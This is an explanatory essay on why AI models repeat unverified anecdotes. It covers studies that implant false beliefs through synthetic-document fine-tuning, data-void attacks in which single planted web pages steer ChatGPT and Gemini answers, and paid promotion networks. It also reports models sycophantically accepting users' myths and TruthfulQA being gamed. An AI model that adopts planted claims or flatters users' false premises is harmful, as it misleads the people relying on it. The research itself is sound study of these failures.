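| After the knowledge cutoff (the date when the training text ends) | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text contradicts it |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the event, but no basic knowledge |
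| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers used three tests to check whether a model applied the false claim implanted in it. If the claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they might ask the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. The answers mostly followed the implanted claims, except for some of the egregious ones.

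Slocum and colleagues then told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find mistakes in a text containing the claim, and had a second model dispute the claim over four turns. The models mostly kept treating claims in the three more plausible classes as true, but gave up egregious ones more easily. One model that used the inverse cube law in physics problems could still identify it as false when criticising someone else's text.

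Extra reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, on six of the claims and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, but it rarely changed its position along the way. A detailed search result describing the true version reduced belief substantially. But an equally detailed false result swayed the original model about as much, which suggests that the effect comes more from models' strong response to supplied text than from any ability to recognise the truth.

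The last tests examined the model's internal states. A simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones usually classed the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers trained classifiers to tell implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. These detected most of the falsehoods, but missed every claim dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five recent claims dated before it.

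Slocum and colleagues made up the claims they implanted and did not study anecdotes. But the easiest claims to implant were plausible ones about events the model knew little about, and anecdotes usually fit that description. The tank story, for example, contradicts nothing basic about armies, cameras or neural networks.

### How many documents it takes, and what they need to say

Models typically began to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. More documents strengthened belief further, especially in egregious claims. When Slocum and colleagues repeated a smaller set of documents while keeping the total amount of training fixed, models believed the plausible claims about as strongly. For one egregious claim, however, belief measured by open questions fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000. Repeated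 copies can therefore have much of the same effect as separate documents, which is another reason for developers to remove duplicates.

Varied documents produced deeper beliefs. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents used the claim much more in related tasks. The game with capitals fits this pattern, since its training statements were short and formulaic, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

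People tell the tank story in many settings, usually to make a point about something else. If the result applies here, a model trained on these varied versions should be more likely to use the story unprompted as an example than one trained on reworded copies of a single page.

Slocum and colleagues varied the apparent authority of the people and institutions in the documents, using well-known real ones, believable fictional ones, or none, and belief was about the same each time. An earlier experiment, however, had suggested that models can learn to give reliable-looking sources more weight. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief in some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

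Whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly mattered much more than whether they were realistic. For the more plausible claims, even a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false had little or no effect. The original model could easily recognise such documents as untrustworthy when asked, but it still learned from them.

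Together with Krestnikov's results, this suggests that agreement among documents matters more than their apparent source. A model could therefore absorb a self-published story with no distinguished source as readily as one attributed to a famous laboratory, provided enough pages repeat it consistently.

### Writing a correction into a model

Editing a model's weights directly may not be a reliable way to remove a legend. Editing methods find where a model stores an association and overwrite it, without retraining the model. Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, one of the best of these methods, which makes edits such as changing "350F" to "450F" after the words "The optimal temperature for cake baking is". To implant a whole story, they split it into single-sentence claims and edited each one. The edited models often picked up one aspect of the story but did poorly across the tests of belief.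 Editing many rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve the results.

AlphaEdit links the model's internal state at the end of a subject, such as "cake baking", to a new object, which suits short facts. But a sentence from a longer story needs context to make sense, and that context becomes part of the internal state, so the edit can attach to the surrounding words instead of the subject. Without the context, the model can't connect the separate edits into one story.

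The researchers were implanting falsehoods, but correcting one would probably run into the same difficulty. "The tank experiment never happened" provides no new object to replace the old one. The better-supported account has several linked parts, including a question at a talk and an Army project that apparently worked. An edit might replace only the clouds and leave the rest of the legend intact.

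Fine-tuning on many documents that tell the better-supported account looks more promising, because the same method succeeded in teaching plausible falsehoods. It is also fairly cheap, at about $80 to generate the documents for one claim. But the method works for both true and false claims, so the developer must already know what to teach. If an anecdote is unverified, 40,000 documents stating that the event never happened would train the model to deny the event more confidently than the evidence allows.

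The developer could instead write documents saying that the story is unconfirmed, but models tend to learn the claim without the qualification. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models came to believe it. This happened in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, and also with claims labelled as fiction. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100-metre gold. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, models still believed six claims at an average rate of 39.9% after specific corrections were added, such as the name of the real winner.

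Part of the explanation may be that a warning is often much shorter than the account it precedes. If a 20-token warning comes before a 480-token account, 96% of the tokens train the model to predict the account. Mayne and colleagues argue that training is also biased towards representing claims as true. A model can learn to represent a claim as false, but further training tends to undo this.

The form of the denial may matter too. *gabeorosan's Shortform*, on LessWrong, describes informal experiments in which a flat statement that the document was false did little to reduce belief. Belief fell significantly when the text quoted a credible expert rejecting the claim or credited the document to a known fiction author. The fiction-author result seems to conflict with the finding that models believe claims labelled as fiction, though naming an author may be a clearer signal than a general label.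 Until someone tests this more carefully, it seems safer for corrective documents to describe what is known and avoid retelling the legend under a warning.

A successful correction can also leave damage behind. Tian and Rizoiu tried to repair a model in which false capitals had replaced the true ones. They trained it on the true statements, because further training on unrelated text had not removed false answers in earlier tests. The model then favoured the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the guessing game, however, it was right only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from chance. Models that received the same correction without the earlier false training were right 88.4% of the time. Most of the repaired model's wrong picks were not the old false capital, so the training had apparently disrupted more than one fact.

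The damage was much smaller when the false statements had originally appeared alongside the true ones, and the model scored 82.7% in the game after correction. This is closer to how the web works, where a legend and its debunking often coexist. Anyone correcting a model should still check how it uses the fact, as well as whether it can state it.

### Concentrated and scattered documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning, half the documents concern a single claim, and the model is trained on them last. In pretraining, documents about a claim are scattered through a huge corpus, and the model keeps training on other text after them. Ten thousand documents about the tank story would be only about one in 44,000 of the FineWeb documents that Zhang and colleagues searched for nonsense pages. Their writers would not have coordinated, so some documents would contradict others.

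Turning a legend into a belief during pretraining could therefore take more or fewer than 2,000 to 10,000 web pages. More may be needed because the documents are diluted and later training may weaken what the model learned from them. But Slocum and colleagues often had to overcome what the model already knew, and most anecdotes don't contradict anything it knows, so the number could also be lower. The bushfire experiment falls somewhere in between, with a false story in under 2% of the training text. As training continued, the number of replies giving the figure 183 fell from 22 of 48 to three, but the models kept reporting numbers that were much too high.

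Concentration can also make a model bring up the topic where it isn't relevant. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a model trained on a false claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced such intrusions. So did starting each synthetic document with a short tag that the model was not trained to predict, because the model learned to associate the topic with the tag. Even with both measures, the model mentioned the topic somewhat more often than before training.

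The training also leaves traces in the model's internal states. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that comparing those states before and after fine-tuning can reveal what the training was about, and that attempts to reduce the traces also affect how strongly the model believes the claim. A legend learned from scattered pages would probably be harder to detect with this method, because there is no separate round of training to compare the model before and after.

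Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that concentrated training on one false claim can make a model worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones more generally. They measured how much more likely a model was to call real things "real" than invented ones. Training on a single claim reduced this gap, while a model trained on about a thousand claims, each stated in its prompt, kept most of it. The two methods differ in more than the number of claims, but the result suggests that a developer who corrects one legend by fine-tuning should check for harm elsewhere.

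The difference between the two kinds of training matters a lot for debunkings. If models always ignored denials during pretraining, they would mainly learn the tank story from an essay that quotes twenty versions of it to reject them. But recent models do well on famous myths such as the one about cracking knuckles, so they must have learned many denials in pretraining or later fine-tuning. None of these experiments tested the harder case of an obscure anecdote debunked in one long essay.

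## Why models state folklore with confidence

If nine in ten tellings of the tank story in a model's training text present it as fact, a model that simply matches that text should give the story a probability of about 0.9. Someone who asks about the story doesn't see that number, only a fluent paragraph that presents the story as fact. The doubt can disappear when the system chooses its words, when it drops the hedges and attributions in its training text, or when developers reward definite answers after pretraining.

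### From a probability to a flat statement

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text but leaves the probabilities themselves out of the answer. Greedy decoding, which Lin and colleagues used for the main test in *TruthfulQA*, always picks the likeliest next token. A model that gives the story 0.9 and its denial 0.1 therefore tells the story every time, and would do so even at 0.51. If the system instead samples tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the same model denies the story in about one answer in ten. A setting called temperature can widen the gap between the probabilities before sampling. A temperature of 0.5 squares each one and rescales the results to add up to 1, which turns 0.9 into 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99.

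Greedy decoding can remove a hedge even when most writers used one. Suppose 60 of 100 passages open with a hedge, split evenly among six words such as "reportedly", "supposedly" and "allegedly", and the other 40 begin "Researchers trained". Greedy decoding picks the most likely first word, "Researchers", and drops the hedge. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would keep a hedge in 60% of answers, but a temperature of 0.5 would keep one in only 27%, because squaring the probabilities shrinks the six rarer openings more than the common one. How often this happens in real models is unknown. In many cases human writers have already removed the hedge, as at least 12 of the papers that repeated the lichen figure did.

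Attributions are useful only if the model distinguishes "Minsky told this story" from "this story is true". *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) tested 15 models on this distinction with 13,000 questions. The models judged statements with 92.1% accuracy in tasks with wording such as "I know" and 85.7% in tasks without it, which suggests that they treat a confident tone as a sign of truth. When a user said they believed that a group of flamingos is called a "conspiracy" and asked whether this was true, Llama-3 70B answered yes, on the grounds that flamingos are known for secretive, coordinated behaviour.

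The models also had trouble with the simpler task of saying whether someone held a belief after being told that they did. When the belief was false, they answered correctly only 54.4% of the time if it was the user's, and 80.7% if it was someone else's, which is closer to the case of a reported anecdote. These models are now old, but Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports that all 24 models in a later study still failed systematically on users' false beliefs.

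Training after pretraining can also weaken the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but its calibration worsened after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for the responses they prefer.

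Even a perfectly calibrated model could state folklore with confidence. Most claims that nine in ten writers agree on are true, so a model can be right about 90% of the claims it assigns a probability of 0.9, with the tank story among the 10% that are false.

### Errors from clean text

A pretrained model will make some errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing writing with the simpler task of judging whether sentences are valid. In their test, half the sentences come from the training text and half are random plausible errors, such as a wrong birthday for a real person. Any language model can be used to classify these sentences, by accepting those it gives a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors and rejecting the rest. A model that had learned to write only valid sentences, in the right proportions, would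 also do well on this test, so a well-calibrated model that does badly on it must write errors.

The result is a lower limit on how often the model is wrong:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudged share of the test) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid answers to a question, E is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.005. If a model with δ close to zero gets 10% of the test wrong, at least 19% of its answers are wrong. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

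Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern that a model could learn. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a text is a standard estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

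A finished product could avoid such errors by answering from a fixed database and saying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would predict ordinary text poorly.

The proof explains invented birthdays much better than it explains the tank story, which many pages repeat. It assumes an error-free corpus, so it does not cover how often a model will copy errors from its training text. Kalai and colleagues discuss false training text in a short paragraph on "garbage in, garbage out". They accept that pretrained models may replicate such errors and consider this too obvious to need formal treatment. They add that later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

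### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers encourage models to guess by grading them like exam candidates, with one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six of them right and scores 76. A developer who goes by the score will prefer the second model, even though it also made 24 false statements.

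Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still rate such a reply below a fair answer that contains made-up information. This account of the incentives is convincing, but it does not come from an experiment comparing models trained under different grading schemes. It would fit Gracia's test on corrected EU law, in which the models almost never gave an answer like "I don't know".

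As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. A model that holds an answer with confidence p can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). For a claim held at 0.9, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer.

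| Confidence in the claim | Expected score at t = 0.5 | At t = 0.75 | At t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.9 |

The scheme discourages guesses, but it does little to stop a model from repeating a legend it is confident about. At t = 0.75, answering with 0.9 confidence has an expected score of 0.6 points, although the model loses 3 if the claim is false. Raising t to 0.95 would make the model abstain, but also on every true claim it holds with 0.9 confidence. If 90 out of 100 such claims are true, answering all of them at t = 0.75 scores 90 − 30 = 60, so answering is better than abstaining even though ten of the answers are false.

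Repeated penalties could teach a model to reject a particular legend if the grader knew it was false, but a grader doesn't know whether an unverified anecdote is true. The best answer to a question about one is that nobody has confirmed it, and a test that grades answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" has no obvious category for that.

### What abstention training can and cannot reach

Developers can also train a model to abstain by showing it examples of refusals or rewarding it for refusing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that the small model Qwen3-8B rarely abstained at first, even on questions it got wrong. After training that rewarded it for avoiding incorrect answers, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with a relative drop in accuracy of less than 15%. *Rewarding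 Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

It is hard to set the right reward for refusing to answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a fixed reward of just 0.05 led a search model trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. Training on examples produced too few refusals. When 20% of the examples were refusals, the model refused only 13.1% of questions, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 53% to 59.5%.

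*KARL* (2026) offers an explanation for why models can learn to abstain too often. The training compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. Early on, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining is the best option in those groups, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to answer.

All this training relies on the model having some sign that it might be wrong. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a misleading pattern removes that sign. The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, employer and other details, and trained small models on the profiles of half of them. They made some surnames predict some of the details, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. They then trained the models to say "I don't know" about people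 outside the profiles. The stronger the link between surnames and details, the less often the models said "I don't know" and the more often they gave wrong answers about people they had seen. Models with a billion weights did no better in this respect than models with 100 million.

The same team looked for the pattern in GPT-5 and three other models, using factual questions from the SimpleQA test. They measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names appeared together more often, the models rated themselves as more confident and repeated the same answer more consistently, even when it was wrong. In the two smaller open models, the researchers could also try to detect errors from the model's internal states and probabilities. Most of the methods they tried did barely better than chance when the names were among those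 that appeared together most often.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to folklore in *Delusions of Large Language Models* by putting errors into the training text. They define a "delusion" as a wrong answer that a model gives with more confidence than its average correct answer. In a synthetic corpus, delusions became more common as the share of false text grew and as the false text became more consistent. Delusions also persisted after refusal training more often than other errors did, and models tended to repeat them when asked to reconsider.

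Estimates of how common delusions (confident errors) are depend heavily on how one measures confidence. Across different measures, they made up 23% to 72% of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's errors on a trivia test, and 21% to 78% of the 7-billion-parameter model's. The larger model made fewer errors, but a similar share of them were confident.

None of these experiments used anecdotes, but their results agree with the arithmetic of the scoring scheme. Together they suggest that abstention training helps where a model is unsure and does little where its training text confidently states something false. It should work better on a story that appeared once in that text, on an obscure blog, than on one that appeared in several textbooks.

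### How *TruthfulQA* aged

In 2021, language models seemed likely to repeat popular errors more often as they grew larger. Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best model they tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. These figures counted declining to answer as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

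Those scores don't measure how often GPT-3 was wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote 437 of the 817 questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and discarding the ones it consistently got right. The finding about model size is more robust. When the researchers changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so their trouble was probably with the misconceptions and not with the form of the questions.

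The trend with size has since ended. *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the test's makers, reports that the most capable models often score highest, and that even models without post-training now seem to improve as they grow. Post-training still helps a lot, since chat models do substantially better than pretrained models of similar general ability. According to the post, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on a new version of the test with two answer choices, although there was no human score for that version.

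By then the test had become a weak measure. Developers have had the questions since 2021 and can train their models to do well on them. The answer choices also hint at which answer is correct. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-answer version was meant to fix this, but Namjoo and colleagues cite a small language model that learned to score 83% on it from the answers alone.

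Part of the leak comes from the subject matter, because the right answer to a question about a misconception is often "no", and a model that has learned to deny things will look truthful. Namjoo and colleagues removed the most revealing pairs of answers, which left 476 of 790. They also note that the best score on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%, from a model with only 8 billion weights. This is probably because the developers of the strongest models no longer submit results, rather than because those models would do worse.

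### Famous myths and how people ask about them

Koopman and Zuccon (2025) found that four language models rejected most of the common psychological myths they were tested on. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, they asked the models whether 50 statements were true, such as the claim that handwriting reveals personality. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model accepted 8% of them, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. In an earlier study, junior psychology students had accepted 63% and senior students 51%.

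The comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Every statement on the list counted as false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would have scored perfectly. The list also comes from a book written to debunk these myths. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the models may have been trained on more text refuting the myths than supporting them, but they could not check this because most developers do not disclose their training data.

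The models had clearly learned arguments both for and against the myths. When the researchers had each model write and then read an explanation of why a statement was a myth, three of the four accepted none of the myths and GPT-4o accepted 8%. When the explanation supported the statement instead, Llama 3.3 accepted 65%, Gemini 51%, GPT-4o 41% and Llama 4 only 4%. Even opening the question with "I truly believe" generally made a model more likely to agree.

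People usually bring up a myth in a request for help that assumes it is true, and seldom ask whether it is. In 2025, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues compared the two situations in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, using 20 myths about the brain and learning, such as the claim that pupils learn better when teaching matches their "learning style". When asked directly, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 misjudged 26% to 27% of the myths, while most studies of teachers and other people find error rates of 40% to 60%.

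The researchers then wrote requests that a teacher might make, such as one for resource ideas to help "my visual learners". The models failed to point out the myth in 51% to 66% of their answers. Asking the models to rely on scientific evidence helped only a little. Asking them to correct unsupported assumptions lowered the failure rate to between 14% and 24%, slightly better than when the researchers asked about the myth directly.

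Richter and colleagues attribute the failures to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe. Some failures may come from answering only the question asked, since a teacher who wants resources hasn't requested a fact-check. In either case, the models often had the correction available and didn't use it. Anecdotes are especially prone to this because people usually want them as illustrations. A lecturer who asks for an example of a network learning the wrong lesson doesn't prompt the model to check whether the tank experiment took place.

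### Stories that nobody has debunked

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) provides the closest evidence on less thoroughly debunked claims. The study tested 178 people in Spain and versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini from May 2025 on 30 statements about autism, 16 of them myths. The models were wrong 44.8% of the time and the people 36.2%. The models did better on widely refuted claims, such as the idea that screens cause autism, and worse on claims about autistic people's social and emotional lives, such as the idea that they have no empathy.

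We would expect this pattern if models depend on written debunkings, but the study is weak evidence that they do. It includes few statements, and the paper gives little detail on how the researchers turned the models' replies into percentages. The human participants were unusually well educated, and about a fifth were close to someone with autism. The researchers also did not count how many pages support or refute each claim.

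No published study seems to have tested 2026 models on anecdotes that nobody has debunked, and the results would probably be mixed. A model may not learn a very obscure story well enough to repeat it, or may abstain because its confidence is low. A very famous story has probably attracted sceptics. The riskiest stories may be those that enough people repeat for a model to learn them but that hardly anyone has checked. The lichen figure spread widely and nobody published its origin until 2024, so it would make a better test than the myth that people use only 10% of their brains.

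Researchers could test this without knowing whether each anecdote is true. They could pair untraceable stories with documented ones of the same kind, such as the tank network with the classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow. They would then ask a model for an example of the point the stories illustrate, without mentioning doubt, and count how often the answer notes that a story has no known source. Repeating the request with an instruction to flag unsupported stories would distinguish information the model lacks from information it leaves out unless prompted.

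## How a single web page enters an answer through live search

Implanting a false claim in a model's weights took thousands of documents, but through live search a single page can be enough.

### From question to citation

When someone asks a chatbot which technology journalists can eat the most hot dogs, the model first turns the question into search queries, often several related ones at once, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". The model's existing associations affect the wording of these queries. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that AI search engines include a brand's name in their queries 67% of the time when the model already associated the brand with the subject, and 11% of the time otherwise.

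A search system then ranks pages by how well they match the queries. Google says its AI features use its ordinary ranking systems. The engines studied in *What Drives AI Citations?* matched pages by meaning and returned different pages than Google or Bing would.

Next, the system selects text from the top pages and places it in the model's input beside the question. Text near the top of a page may have an advantage. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, found that an early summary raised the odds of ChatGPT citing a page by about a third but did not affect whether ChatGPT retrieved the page. They speculate that the model may read only the beginning of a page.

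The model then writes an answer in its own words and can present a page author's opinion as its own. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that ChatGPT used the first person in 79% of its recommendations, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

Finally, the system adds links to some of its sources. On a set of hard research questions, ChatGPT cited 229 of the 9,587 retrieved pages that Guerra and colleagues examined. Few readers follow the links. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that people clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary.

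### When only one page has an answer

A false page on a popular subject competes with many others in the search ranking, and the model may also see text that contradicts it. If only one page addresses the question, that page can rank first even if it is poor, and the model has nothing to compare it with. Researchers call such a gap in the web's coverage a data void.

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a ranking of "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a little-visited personal website as a test, and put himself first. He described the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. The others on the list were invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to appear. Germain claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that does not exist, according to Gizmodo's *You Can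 ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude reportedly did not, though Gizmodo points out it may have been slower to pick up the page.

The answers changed after Germain published the story. When Gizmodo asked again, Google's AI Overview stated that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first gave a hypothetical ranking of well-known reporters. When pressed for real information, it described Germain's claim as coming from a single misleading or humorous source, and linked to the original page and later coverage. The companies may have intervened, but the change could also have come from search alone, since pages explaining the hoax now existed.

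Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, and failed. Germain guesses that the BBC report and several blog posts had strengthened the original claim in search, even though the BBC had reported that it was false. If so, debunking a story can help it rank in search while also giving the model a reason to reject it.

### How often one page is enough

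Guerra and colleagues ran this kind of test on 56 invented claims about subjects with little or no reliable coverage, for example that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They published one page about each claim. Twenty-five days later they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. Of the 504 answers, 31% used text from the planted page or linked to it, though the rate depended heavily on where the page was published.

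| Website | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, over six years old | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New, submitted to Google by hand | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Of the 149 answers that used a page's content, 40 included a warning or hedge. The models therefore repeated an invented claim without a warning in 109 of 504 answers, or 22%. A sceptical question made little difference to whether the content appeared. Among answers that used the content, however, 41% included a warning when the question was sceptical, compared with 16% when it was neutral.

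All the questions mentioned the invented claim or term, so the experiment doesn't show how often a planted story would turn up unprompted. But people who have heard an anecdote tend to ask about it in its own terms, and adding two phrases from the page to a neutral question raised ChatGPT's rate from 29% to 39%.

### Lists that rank their own author first

Businesses use the same method to sell things. Gizmodo reports that Germain found AI answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey that came directly from press releases. A common format is the "best of" list in which a company ranks its own product first.

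In the interview, Germain said that ChatGPT cites such a list in about 44% of cases when people look for the best of something. The number seems to come from *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (Allsopp, 2025), a study by the marketing company Ahrefs of 26,283 source URLs. But according to a summary by Stan Ventures, almost 44% of the pages were "best" lists of all kinds, including lists by writers with nothing to sell, so the claim had changed in retelling, as the lichen figure did.

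Peec AI, which analyses brands' visibility in AI search, examined 232,000 citations of lists about software between December 2025 and February 2026 and found that about 11% went to lists whose publisher ranked itself first. The share was 3.6% for ChatGPT, 10.3% for Google's AI Mode and 10.4% for Perplexity. These are shares of citations to lists, so the shares of all citations must be lower.

*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) reports that, of roughly 150,000 citations in answers about various brands, 2.9% went to the brand's own site and 75.2% to the sites of other businesses, such as its competitors. A rival's list may therefore affect a company's reputation more than anything the company publishes.

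Some promotion looks like the work of many unrelated writers. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, paid a Chinese vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company, and traced the accounts that posted them to a network of 3,755 accounts. They also asked nine assistants ten buyers' questions. For the nine questions about product categories, the assistants cited 1,580 pages that the researchers could retrieve. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of these pages. Counting copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2%, and also counting every page that named the relevant client raised it to 20%, though that figure includes genuine coverage.

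The network promoted one client, a bicycle brand, as the king in a supposedly traditional ranking of "one king and four queens". Baidu's assistant repeated the ranking in two of three attempts, and in one it cited two pages that shared a 2,630-character passage. This is paid circular sourcing, and a reader who saw two references could easily have thought that two independent sources agreed.

In a larger set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in 68%. Clients that paid for more articles were not mentioned measurably more often. Some clients also have genuine coverage, so Tang and colleagues can't tell how many mentions the articles caused.

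### What search companies did in 2026

In April, a Google spokesperson said the company knew about low-quality lists and was working to combat them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026). On 15 May, Google clarified its spam policies to state that they also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search, PPC Land (2026) reported. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* connects the change to the BBC's investigation, though Google says it was already enforcing these rules.

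It is hard to tell how much has improved. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that ChatGPT's citations of lists fell by 30% between December 2025 and January 2026, while Peec AI saw no systematic correction over a similar period. Both findings may be right, because Seer counted all lists and Peec measured the share that were self-promotional. The search consultant Lily Ray found that several companies with many self-promotional lists lost 30% to 50% of their visibility in ordinary search early in the year, according to Search Engine Land. Google has not confirmed that it caused the losses.

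Targeting ranked lists alone probably won't work for long. After a national broadcast in March exposed the practice in China, ranked lists fell from 50% of the network's articles on its main platform in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while articles framed as buyers' questions became more common. The bicycle campaign published mostly rankings until the end of August, then switched in the first days of September to other formats, mainly "corrections" that called rankings misleading and then praised the same brand.

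### When a weaker source appears twice

Search often returns pages that disagree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether a model's choice between conflicting claims depends on who made them. They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products, so that a model couldn't rely on what it had learned in training. Two tables might give different nationalities for the same person. They gave the pairs to 13 open models with between 3 and 72 billion weights and asked which answer was right.

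The researchers measured each answer's probability first with no sources named, and then with each table attributed to an invented source. If the probability of an answer rises from 50% to 60% when its table is attributed to a government agency and the other table to a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. They showed every pair in both orders, because an answer's position also affects how likely models are to choose it.

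All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Most models chose a side in most cases even when given the option "Can't be answered", though they had no good basis for choosing.

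This ranking should make a model less likely to trust a blogger over a newspaper, but repetition reversed it. The researchers paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting social media claim presented in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points |
| The same table twice from one user | 30.0 points |
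| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, every model came to favour the social media claim. In the third, the models still preferred the government agency, even though as many users supported the social media claim as in the first case.

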